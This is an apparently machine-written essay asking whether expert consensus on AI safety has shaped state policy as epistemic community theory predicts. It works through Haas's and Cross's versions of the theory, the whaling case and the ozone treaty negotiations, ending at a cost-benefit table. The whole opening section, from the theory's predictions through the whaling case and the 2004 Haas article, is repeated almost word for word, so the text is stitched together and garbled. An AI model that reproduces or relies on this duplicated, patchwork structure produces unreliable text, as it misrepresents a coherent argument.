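# Has expert consensus on AI safety moved state policy as epistemic community theory predicts?

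## What does epistemic community theory predict?

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on the causes of a problem, how to weigh evidence about it, and what governments should do. Political scientists use the idea to explain one kind of international cooperation, in which governments face a problem they do not understand, ask specialists to explain it, and change what they want as a result. In the standard example, atmospheric scientists helped bring about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that obliges states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

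Since 2023, researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have seemed to be in a similar position. The problem is new and technical, many prominent experts have jointly warned about it, and governments have listened to them, but few binding rules have followed. Whether this record counts for or against the theory depends on what the theory predicts, which its founders left partly for others to work out.

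### Who counts as an epistemic community

The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the phrase to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. It had a rather grand meaning at first, something close to a shared way of seeing social reality. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, brought it down to a collection of actual people whom a researcher can name. An epistemic community, on his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

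1. normative beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act on the problem;
2. causal beliefs, drawn from their analysis of the problem, about how it arises and which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, meaning common standards for judging what counts as good evidence in their field;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices directed at the problem, presumably because the members think human welfare will gain from it.

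Members of an epistemic community must share a policy enterprise as well as knowledge. Physicists who agree on the half-life of plutonium might form one if they also agree on what governments should do with plutonium. These communities are usually small, and their members need not be natural scientists or meet formally. Haas wanted to explain the political influence of advice, whether or not the advice was correct, so a community could confirm the theory by persuading governments of something false.

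The two grids with which Haas separated these networks from their neighbours combine into one table.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed knowledge base | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interest group or social movement | yes | no | disputed or absent | yes |
| Discipline or profession | no | yes | yes | no |
| Legislature or government agency | no | no | disputed or absent | no |

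Economists are a profession, because they share methods but have different goals. The followers of Keynes come much closer to an epistemic community, because they agreed on how economies fail and on what the state should do about it. It is harder to tell an epistemic community from an interest group or a movement from outside, since all of them lobby. Haas proposed that if new findings undermined its members' causal beliefs, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This test is difficult to apply because few networks see their beliefs so clearly refuted. A more practical test is to read what the members published before the issue became political and ask whether their policy goals grew out of that work.

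Even the founding volume was strict about membership. It examined seven expert groups, and Haas classed two of them as merely "epistemic-like".

### From uncertainty to cooperation

Most theories of international relations presume that a state knows its own interests and ask only how it will pursue them. Epistemic community theory holds that on many technical problems a state does not know its interests. Haas had two sorts of uncertainty in mind. A state's success may depend on what other states choose, and its actions may have many consequences that it can only partly estimate. More data will not resolve either, because officials lack an explanation of which process leads to which harm, how fast, and what would interrupt it.

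Uncertainty can lead decision makers to seek advice, but habit is strong in ministries, and they often look for outside help only after a crisis or shock. Experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news. Once ministers ask for advice, experts can explain causes and effects, who would gain or lose from a given action, how the problem relates to others, and which policies would work.

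Haas conceded that governments consult experts not only to learn but also to justify a policy they have already chosen, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to support a decision to wait and see. Scholars of organisations expect officials to defer to credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Haas allowed for both, and added that experts brought in for show sometimes push a policy much further than the government intended.

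Next, the theory predicts that experts have lasting influence when they take seats on advisory committees, posts in regulatory agencies and research bodies, places on national delegations, and jobs in the secretariats of international organisations. This prediction most distinguishes the theory from a general faith in good ideas. Governments have often reacted quite differently to the same expert consensus, and Haas concluded that putting knowledge to use depends on the ability of the people who convey it "to gain and exercise bureaucratic power".

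From those posts, the experts change what the state takes its interests to be. Sometimes they tell decision makers directly where the national interest lies. More often they draw attention to certain features of the problem and rule out some options, leaving decision makers to work out the national interest themselves and choose among the options that remain.

The theory predicts that coordination between governments comes last. Once governments accept the same account of a problem, they begin to want compatible policies, and those that acted first press the others. The institutions they then build can keep cooperation going after the balance of power that produced it has shifted. Haas added that the experts' account has to show that cooperation is needed, a condition people tend to forget. Negotiations over international commodity prices collapsed after governments listened to experts, who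 were coming to agree that joint action would bring no joint gains.

### Conditions and failures

Haas accepted that expert consensus does not always change policy. How far states follow expert networks, he wrote, "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". In the special issue, John Ikenberry found that the economists who planned the post-war monetary order could agree only in areas removed from political struggle. When experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds.

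Later scholars added scope conditions, which must hold for the prediction to apply, and Cross gathers them from about a dozen studies. Experts persuade more easily when the issue is new or complex, when decision makers are unhappy with existing policy, when the experts can reach everyone whose consent matters, and when they shape the terms of debate early, before anyone is defending a decision. It also helps if rival networks are less united, if respected quantitative data are available, if the problem concerns natural rather than social systems, and if the remedy fits the norms of existing institutions. Several of these amount to the same condition, that nobody powerful has yet worked out what they would lose from the remedy. Advanced AI easily meets the conditions on novelty and complexity, but not the one on natural systems.

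The theory's founding volume includes a case, whaling, in which an epistemic community had only limited influence. The International Whaling Commission, through which states regulate whaling, tightened its management procedures in 1974 and adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, Peterson (1992) followed three groups that competed to influence governments: whaling industry managers, environmental campaigners, and cetologists, the scientists who study whales. The cetologists met Haas's definition of an epistemic community, but they shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The industry had more influence before then, and the environmentalists had more afterwards.

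Two trained cetologists, Remington Kellogg and J. L. McHugh, held the American seat on the whaling commission in succession from 1949 to 1970, so a lack of official position does not explain why the industry had its way for much of that time. A better explanation may be that the scientists lacked quantitative evidence. In a note, Peterson quotes the fisheries scientist John Gulland as remarking that in 1955 almost nobody was doing quantitative work on whale stocks, and that the scientists at the commission's meetings had little training for it. They had access but could say little that an industry manager could not dispute, so their failure is consistent with the theory.

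The later decline is harder for the theory to explain. The science had improved by then, and *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission (2019)* credits better advice as an important reason for the commission's turn to conservation. But the same chapter then describes a battle over values in which states paid little attention to more sophisticated science. The question had changed from how many whales the fleets could safely take to whether anyone should kill whales at all, which cetology cannot answer.

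Two other points in Peterson's account matter for any test of the theory. US efforts to make other states comply were central in 1974 and again in 1982, so the binding rules rested on power as well as argument. Even in their weak periods, the cetologists helped rule out the most extreme options, which were the heaviest hunting in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest protection later. That kind of influence leaves little evidence, because its effect is that something did not happen.

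In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), Haas argues, as Cross reports it, that expertise carries most weight when people see the experts as having integrity and as free from political interference. This is in tension with Haas's 1992 causal chain, in which experts gain influence by entering government, because every post they accept gives opponents a reason to doubt their independence. The theory needs experts to be close enough to government to shape what policymakers want but independent enough to be believed, and I know of no rule for how close that is.

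## What does epistemic community theory predict?

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to weigh evidence about it and what governments should do. Political scientists use the idea to explain international cooperation in which governments face a problem they do not understand, turn to specialists and change what they want as a result. In the standard example, atmospheric scientists helped bring about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that obliges states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

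Since 2023, researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seem to have been in a similar position. The problem is new and technical, many prominent experts have jointly warned about it, and governments have heard their concerns, but few binding rules have followed. Whether this record supports or undermines the theory depends on what the theory predicts, which its founders left partly unspecified.

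### Who counts as an epistemic community

The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the phrase to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. Some early users gave it a rather grand meaning, close to a shared way of seeing social reality. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, brought it down to a collection of actual people whom a researcher can name. An epistemic community, on his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

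1. normative beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act on the problem;
2. causal beliefs, which they draw from their analysis of the problem, about how it arises and which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, meaning common standards for judging what counts as good evidence in their field;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably because they think human welfare will gain from it.

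Members of an epistemic community must share a policy enterprise as well as knowledge. Ten thousand physicists who agree on the half-life of plutonium are not an epistemic community, but a few dozen of them who also agree on what governments should do with plutonium might be. These communities are usually small, and their members need not be natural scientists or meet formally. They also need not be right, because Haas wanted to explain the political influence of advice whether or not it was correct. A community could therefore confirm the theory by persuading governments of something false.

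The two grids with which he separated these networks from their neighbours combine into one table.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed knowledge base | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interest group or social movement | yes | no | disputed or absent | yes |
| Discipline or profession | no | yes | yes | no |
| Legislature or government agency | no | no | disputed or absent | no |

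Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but want different things. The followers of Keynes, who agreed on how economies fail and on what the state should do about it, come much closer to an epistemic community. It is harder for outsiders to tell such a community from an interest group or a movement, since all of them lobby. Haas suggested that if new findings undermined the members' causal beliefs, an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This test is difficult to run because few networks ever see their beliefs so clearly refuted. It is more practical to read what the members published before the issue became political and ask whether their policy goals grew out of that work.

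Even the founding volume applied the label strictly, describing two of the seven expert groups it examined as only "epistemic-like".

### From uncertainty to cooperation

Epistemic community theory starts from the premise that, on many technical problems, states do not know their own interests. Many other theories of international relations presume that states do know them and ask only how they will pursue them. Haas described two kinds of uncertainty. A state's success may depend on what other states choose, and its actions may have many consequences that it can only partly estimate. More raw data will not resolve either, because officials lack an explanation of which processes lead to which harms and what would interrupt them.

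Uncertainty can lead decision makers to seek advice, but habit is strong in ministries, and they often look for outside help only after a crisis or shock. Experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news. When ministers ask for advice, experts can explain causes and effects, who would win and lose from a given step, how the problem relates to others, and which policies might work.

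Haas conceded that governments also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to support a decision to wait and see. Scholars of organisations expect officials to defer to credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Haas allowed for both kinds of deference, and added that experts whom politicians consult for their own purposes sometimes move policy much further than those politicians intended.

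The theory next predicts that experts have lasting influence when they sit on advisory committees, join national delegations, and work in regulatory agencies, research bodies and the secretariats of international organisations. This prediction most distinguishes the theory from a general faith in good ideas. Governments have often reacted differently to the same expert consensus, and Haas concluded that putting knowledge to use depends on the ability of the people who hold it "to gain and exercise bureaucratic power".

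From those posts, they change how the state understands its interests. Sometimes they tell decision makers directly where the national interest lies. They can also emphasize certain features of the problem and rule out certain options, leaving decision makers to draw their own conclusions and choose from the options that remain.

The last predicted step is coordination. Governments that accept the same account of a problem begin to want compatible outcomes, and those that moved first influence the others. The institutions they build can sustain cooperation after the balance of power that produced it has shifted. Governments coordinate only if the experts' account shows a need for cooperation. Haas cites one set of talks on international commodity arrangements that collapsed after a consensus emerged that joint action would bring no joint gains.

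### Conditions and failures

Nobody in the founding volume claimed that expert consensus always changes state policy. Haas wrote that the extent to which states follow expert networks "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". John Ikenberry, a contributor to the volume, found that the economists who planned the post-war monetary order could agree only in areas removed from political struggle. When experts split into rival factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political grounds.

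Later scholars added scope conditions, circumstances that must hold for the prediction to apply, which Cross collects from the literature. Experts persuade more easily when the issue is new or complex, when decision makers are unhappy with existing policy, when the experts can reach everyone whose consent matters, and when they work on the terms of the early debate, before anyone is defending a decision. They also do better when rival networks are less united, when respected quantitative data are available, when the problem concerns natural rather than social systems, and when the remedy fits the norms of existing institutions. Several of these conditions nearly amount to one, that no powerful people have yet worked out what they would lose from the remedy. Advanced AI easily meets the conditions on novelty and complexity but not the one on natural systems.

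Whaling is a case from the theory's founding volume in which an epistemic community had limited influence. The International Whaling Commission, through which states regulate whaling, adopted stricter management procedures in 1974 and a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) follows three groups that competed for influence over governments: whaling industry managers, environmental campaigners, and cetologists, the scientists who study whales. The cetologists were the epistemic community, but they shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The industry had more influence before then, and the environmentalists had more afterwards.

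Two trained cetologists, Remington Kellogg and J. L. McHugh, held the American seat on the commission in succession from 1949 to 1970. The industry still got its way for much of that time, so a lack of official position does not explain cetologists' weak influence in the early years. A remark by the fisheries scientist John Gulland, which Peterson quotes in a note, may explain it better. Gulland said that in 1955 almost nobody was doing quantitative work on whale stocks, and that the scientists at the commission's meetings had little training for it. They had access but could say little that an industry manager could not dispute, so their failure is consistent with the theory.

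The later decline is harder for the theory to explain. By then the science had improved, and *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) credits better advice as one important reason for the commission's turn to conservation. But the same chapter then describes a battle over values in which the commission paid little regard to more sophisticated science. The dispute had shifted from how many whales the fleets could safely take to whether anyone should kill whales at all, which cetology can't settle.

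Two other points in Peterson's account matter for any test of the theory. US pressure on other states to comply was central in 1974 and again in 1982, so the binding rules rested on power as well as argument. Even when the cetologists were weak, they helped to prevent the most extreme options, which were the heaviest hunting in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest protection later. Such influence is real but hard to document, because its effect is that something did not happen.

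According to Cross, Haas's 2004 article *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* argues that expertise carries most weight when people see the experts as having integrity and as free from political interference. This is in tension with the chain Haas proposed in 1992, in which experts gain influence by entering government, because every post they accept gives opponents a reason to doubt their independence. Experts have to be close enough to governments to shape what governments want and far enough away to keep the public's trust, and it is unclear what the right distance is.

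Earlier work tended to ask whether an epistemic community existed. Cross revises the theory by treating a community's strength as a matter of degree, and her main hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence. She would measure cohesion by how selective and demanding members' recruitment and training are, how often and how informally they meet, how far they share professional norms (including norms for reaching consensus), and whether they have a common culture, though none of these is indispensable. Her examples come mostly from the European Union, where senior military officials firmly instructed to oppose an existing consensus will often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

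She also gives uncertainty a smaller role. In her view it is a nearly permanent feature of world politics, and a crisis makes governments more likely to consult experts but not more likely to follow their advice. Agreement among the experts can change the outcome. Through much of the nineteenth century, scientists could not settle whether cholera came from a microbe or from foul vapours. They reached a consensus in the late 1890s, and governments could then enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

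The cohesion hypothesis is plausible, but Cross proposes it more than she tests it. Her strongest cases are ambassadors and generals who already hold office, so it is hard to tell whether cohesion or position explains their influence. Her wider definition, which admits diplomats, soldiers and clergy, also makes it easier to find an epistemic community behind any policy change. It remains unclear how much agreement a community needs. Adler (1992) found that the American arms-control experts whose ideas shaped a Cold War missile treaty were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Other critics, who put power and bargaining first, doubt that expert agreement has much effect, however strong it is.

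### Five levels of influence

If influence comes in degrees, a test needs a scale, and neither Haas nor Cross provides one. A scale of five outcomes, in increasing order of how much they usually burden a government, is enough.

*Access* means that experts get a hearing or a seat at meetings. The cetologists had access in the 1950s but gained little else. *Agenda* means that governments take up a problem, or a way of describing it, that experts put to them. When a network of specialists on services such as banking and insurance began its work, governments did not speak of services as trade. According to Cross's summary, the specialists persuaded them to, and services entered the world trade talks. *Agreed text* means that governments adopt a text whose content came from experts. The generals and admirals of the European Union's Military Committee were instrumental in writing a 2005 paper on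 Europe's long-term defence needs, which the member states accepted.

*New institutions* are lasting bodies with a staff and a mandate. British and American Keynesian economists helped shape the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. *Binding rules* are duties in law or treaty that a public authority can enforce, such as those in the Montreal Protocol. Pledges, declarations and accords count as agreed text, not binding rules, however their signatories describe them.

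The levels are ranked by how much they burden a government, and governments need not reach them in that order. A government may found an institute to avoid passing a law, so a gain at one level is not always a step towards the next. The whaling moratorium shows that states can also adopt a binding rule when some other group has more influence than the experts.

### Five predictions

The chain yields five predictions that evidence could contradict, and they are not equally telling.

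The theory predicts that governments uncertain about a problem will seek out experts before they settle on a policy. It would count against the theory if a government admitted that it did not understand the problem but still left it to its own officials or the companies concerned, or if it consulted experts only after deciding. The first outcome is plausible, because the economist Oliver Williamson, whom Haas cites in a footnote, argued that organisations under uncertainty tend to develop their own sources of information instead of turning to outsiders. Early consultation would be only weak evidence for the theory, since ministers also consult experts for political cover.

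Members of the community should then gain official posts. Researchers can count these from delegation lists, agency staff lists and the bylines of background papers. The prediction fails if the experts are still petitioning from outside government year after year, or if the posts go to people who do not share their causal beliefs. How experts behave in office also matters. Agencies mostly defend their missions and budgets, and an expert who starts doing the same is acting as an ordinary official.

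States in which members hold such posts should act sooner and go further than states in which they do not. This is the theory's most demanding prediction, and Haas called for this comparison across countries and across the periods before, during and after a community's activity. It would count against the theory if the two sets of states behaved alike. It would count nearly as much against it if governments committed themselves first and hired the experts afterwards, since the appointments would then be a result of the policy. Outside pressure can also distort the comparison. As Peterson notes, Japan faced American sanctions in 1976 if it formally objected to a zero quota on one stock of whales, so observers could infer little about the standing of Japanese scientists from its response.

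Epistemic community theory predicts that government positions will move towards the experts' positions. Checking this requires a record of what governments and experts each wanted before they met. It counts against the prediction if a government's position stays the same or moves away from the experts', or if its public language changes but its negotiators' instructions do not. Movement towards the experts' positions is weaker evidence if the new position also suits the country's leading firms.

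Epistemic community theory predicts that experts lose influence over policy when they stop agreeing. If a community divided in public but kept its influence, that would contradict the prediction and suggest that governments had been using the experts for something other than their knowledge. The prediction would survive a case in which a united community lost influence, but such a case would show that agreement is not enough to keep it.

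### How to trace influence

Counting posts and comparing positions can show a correlation. To find out whether one thing caused the other, researchers use process tracing, following a decision step by step to learn how officials reached it and who supplied its content. Haas called the work "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members of the epistemic community and uses their early publications, legislative testimony, speeches and interviews to establish what they believed. The researcher then traces what the members did and whom they persuaded at each point. The last two steps, which enthusiasts skip, are to name the credible alternatives that the experts' influence closed off and to consider other explanations for what the decision makers did.

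Suppose a treaty contains a numerical limit, and the claim is that experts supplied it. A researcher using process tracing would try to find out when the number first appeared in a draft, whose paper it came from, who carried it to the delegation, and what the ministry wanted the month before. Some of this evidence can only disprove the claim. If the ministry had the number before the experts did, they did not supply it, but if the experts had it first, that does not show that they supplied it. Other evidence can come close to proving the claim. A negotiating brief that repeats an expert's memorandum and contradicts the ministry's earlier position is strong evidence, but the absence of such a brief shows little, because officials seldom record where they got an idea.

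The hardest part of testing the theory is estimating what the government would have done without the experts. Countries where the community was absent and the years before it formed offer some guide. This is especially difficult for AI because the events are so recent. Most internal papers remain closed, so researchers must rely on published drafts and participants' recollections. Experts have an incentive to remember themselves as influential, and ministers may credit or disown them to suit the politics of the moment.

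## How did ozone scientists help bring about a binding treaty?

The ozone case is easier to trace than most because its files opened early. For his study *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas conducted more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi between 1988 and 1990. He also read files from the US State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which organised the negotiations. Other scholars who have since studied the case largely agree on the order of events but disagree about what drove them.

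### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked like ideal chemicals. They do not burn, poison people or corrode pipes, and after their invention in the 1930s companies put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that for decades nobody considered what CFCs might do thirty miles up. He has firsthand knowledge of the story and a stake in it.

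In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying emissions from NASA rockets, theorised that free chlorine in the stratosphere could start a chain reaction and destroy ozone for decades, but they thought very little chlorine got that high. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source. Most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift upwards intact until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer, and researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1 per cent of it would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

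Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. A senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told the Senate that the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", which was a fair description of the evidence but not of the risk. American consumers still soon cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties. Johnson Wax, a large maker of spray cans, stopped using CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*.

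Congress followed in 1977 with a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could "reasonably" expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to prove harm. In 1978 it banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols, and American production of such aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. According to Sunstein, all this was easy because people can picture skin cancer and can live without spray cans.

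European governments had access to the same research as the United States but did much less. The European public was mostly indifferent, and manufacturers warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs. The European Community, which negotiated for its member states, took formal decisions on CFCs in 1980 and 1982, but most members relied on voluntary codes and other symbolic measures. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

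American policy then stalled too. In 1982, under President Reagan, US delegates at international talks indicated that the country would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if it had known then what it knew by 1982. The government changed course in 1983 and asked other countries to copy its ban, a proposal that would have cost Americans almost nothing.

### The ozone hole and the road to Montreal

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limits on CFCs because the Americans and Europeans could not agree on any.

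Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a finding so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had not shown the drop because their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The British government, which opposed CFC controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that year, and Benedick alleges a political motive. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association made up the shortfall because its members wanted the uncertainty resolved either way.

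Meanwhile, about 150 scientists from various countries, under American leadership, had been reviewing what was known about the stratosphere. Their 1986 assessment, nearly 1,100 pages long, concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would cause large ozone losses. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. Formal negotiations opened in December. The United States proposed cuts of 95 per cent, and the European Community proposed a freeze.

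The American position nearly collapsed in 1987, when officials at the White House budget office and elsewhere tried to weaken it. Some suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, an idea the press and Congress ridiculed. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for strong action, the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs, and Reagan personally confirmed the strong position. Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September and settled on a 50 per cent cut.

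### What the Protocol required

The Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC consumption from its 1986 level by 1998 and freeze halon consumption from 1992. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing the chemicals instead.

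The Protocol gave developing countries more time. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90 per cent of the problem. Poorer states could increase consumption up to a set level for ten years to meet "basic domestic needs", and then had ten years to halve it.

The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs, and in goods that depend on them, with countries that did not join. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in a report for the US Department of Energy, gave air conditioners and refrigerators as examples. These measures were aimed mainly at states that stayed out, although Sunstein describes them as sanctions for states that fail to comply. They made it costly to refuse the treaty and still sell CFCs to its members, and they reduced the risk that factories would move to those countries that had not joined.

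### The evidence arrives, and the treaty tightens

Scientists were flying instruments over Antarctica while diplomats finished the text of the Protocol. Their preliminary results, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that NASA had convened to re-examine all earlier measurements, reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. The panel attributed the losses, including the Antarctic hole, to CFCs and halons. The models behind the Protocol had predicted neither the hole nor the wider decline.

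The Ozone Trends Panel produced the best evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, but it reported six months after governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs. Sunstein gets the order wrong when he lists the panel among the assessments that helped lead to the protocol.

Positions then shifted quickly. Before the end of March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The European Community agreed in March 1989 to ban them. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end all CFC production and use by 2000. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, which Benedick calls the first global environmental fund.

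The London meeting was scheduled before anyone knew what it would have to decide. Article 6 of the Protocol required the parties to reassess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each reassessment, the parties had to convene panels of experts, who would report to them through the treaty's secretariat. The first four panels reported in 1989. UNEP described their reports as the judgement of several hundred experts from developed and developing countries, after extensive peer review. Two American officials, Robert Watson and Daniel Albritton, chaired the science panel in that round and the next, in 1991, when UNEP counted contributions from seventy-nine scientists in twenty-eight countries.

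A voting rule made the reports more powerful. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds all parties without new ratification. The 1987 text also required that majority to account for at least half of consumption. The London amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. Adding a chemical to the list requires a full amendment. By the time of Benedick's testimony, the list had grown from eight chemicals to more than ninety.

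The panels may not explain all of this. *International Environmental Negotiations* (Parson 1997), a review of three books on the subject, highlights another explanation, from a chapter by Szell. Governments that wanted strong controls pushed through measures whenever public concern was high, and the measures stayed when concern faded. These governments could also open with extreme demands and still gain ground after retreating, while their opponents could ask for nothing weaker than the status quo. Parson notes that this process could keep tightening a treaty beyond what the evidence justified. In the ozone case, the evidence kept pointing to a more serious problem, so both explanations predict the same result and the case cannot distinguish between them.

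### Haas: scientists with allies in office

Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered information about CFCs, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members' methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments made decisions. He claims they affected the timing and strictness of the rules. Their most important success was with the United States and DuPont, because once those two moved, other governments and firms faced a different situation.

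A UCLouvain chart, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists as members Molina, Rowland, Stolarski, Cicerone, Farman, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, and two Harvard physicists. It also lists Watson of NASA, EPA head Lee Thomas, and two State Department officials, Benedick and his superior John Negroponte. The members from UNEP are its director, the microbiologist Mostafa Tolba, and the meteorologist Peter Usher.

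Haas argues that the United States moved before Europe because members of the epistemic community held these posts. They ran the agency that wrote the US rules and led the US delegation. They also had some control of the international process. According to UNEP, delegates to one of its preparatory meetings unanimously elected Benedick chairman, though associations of chemical, aerosol, foam and frozen-food companies also took part in the meeting.

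In Europe, companies had better access to the negotiations. Their executives often served on official delegations, and Benedick says the Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. According to Haas, the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers drafted its positions, so the drafts could become stricter once Britain rotated out of the group. But the full committee worked by consensus, so Britain could still block them.

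The comparison supports the theory's prediction that states act sooner where experts hold office, but it has two problems. The first American ban dates from 1978, before Thomas, Negroponte or Benedick held the posts that put them on the chart, and it owed more to newspapers, shoppers and Congress. Outsiders also mattered in the next decade. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling EPA to produce its plan to protect the ozone layer long before the science was certain.

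Another problem is that Haas counts officials as members of the community, including Benedick, who led the American negotiating team. If Benedick belongs because he pushed for controls, then his success in getting them is not independent evidence that the community influenced the United States. A stricter test would count only people who published their causal beliefs before the politics began. Molina and Rowland pass it, but Benedick and Thomas, who were not researchers, do not. This still leaves a narrower claim, that scientists persuaded particular officials who then won fights inside their government.

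### Litfin: the science did not speak for itself

Karen Litfin began *Ozone Discourses* (1994) intending to apply Haas's theory to the ozone negotiations. As Parson reports, she found that her evidence did not support the simple account that experts reach a consensus and governments then cooperate. Scientists had not fully agreed by 1987. Their knowledge could not determine a policy without further assumptions, such as how fast CFC use would grow, and it could be interpreted in several ways that suited different governments.

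Projections of harm depended heavily on assumptions about growth in CFC emissions. Haas notes that models assuming growth of 2.5 per cent a year projected health effects 90 per cent greater than models assuming 1.2 per cent. Chemists had no special knowledge of future demand for refrigerators. Litfin identifies 1986 as the turning point because participants then began to ask what would happen if production kept growing for decades. The chemistry had changed little, but this question made it look reckless to delay action.

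She gives much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", technically skilled officials of fairly low rank who interpreted the science for their superiors and for negotiators. She argues that they inevitably shaped it to serve political ends. She also doubts delegates' claim that they ignored the ozone hole in 1987. Nobody had yet reliably linked it to CFCs, but it made precautionary readings of the evidence easier to accept.

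Benedick disagrees with her about what drove the talks but agrees about the evidence. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful depletion over the middle latitudes. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels, and the available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had fallen. He concludes that governments acted on a balance of probabilities, and that some European leaders used uncertainty as an excuse for delay. DuPont, too, called a freeze a justified precaution while denying any imminent hazard.

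Litfin's book is therefore strong evidence against the idea that proof produced the treaty. It is weaker evidence against Haas, who never required the experts' shared beliefs to be proven. Her knowledge brokers also seem much like members of his epistemic community who hold office. Litfin and Haas disagree about whether these people conveyed the science to ministers or reshaped it in the process. Parson complains that Litfin offers no rival hypothesis and admits that her approach cannot test one. That criticism seems right, and it leaves open how much the framing changed the outcome.

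### Costs, benefits and DuPont's substitutes

Sunstein's simpler explanation is that the United States stood to gain enormously. He reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars, along with projections of ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
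| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States should have halved its CFCs even if nobody else did, so it had no incentive to cheat. It still wanted a treaty because, as the bottom row shows, American cuts alone would have made almost no difference by 2100.

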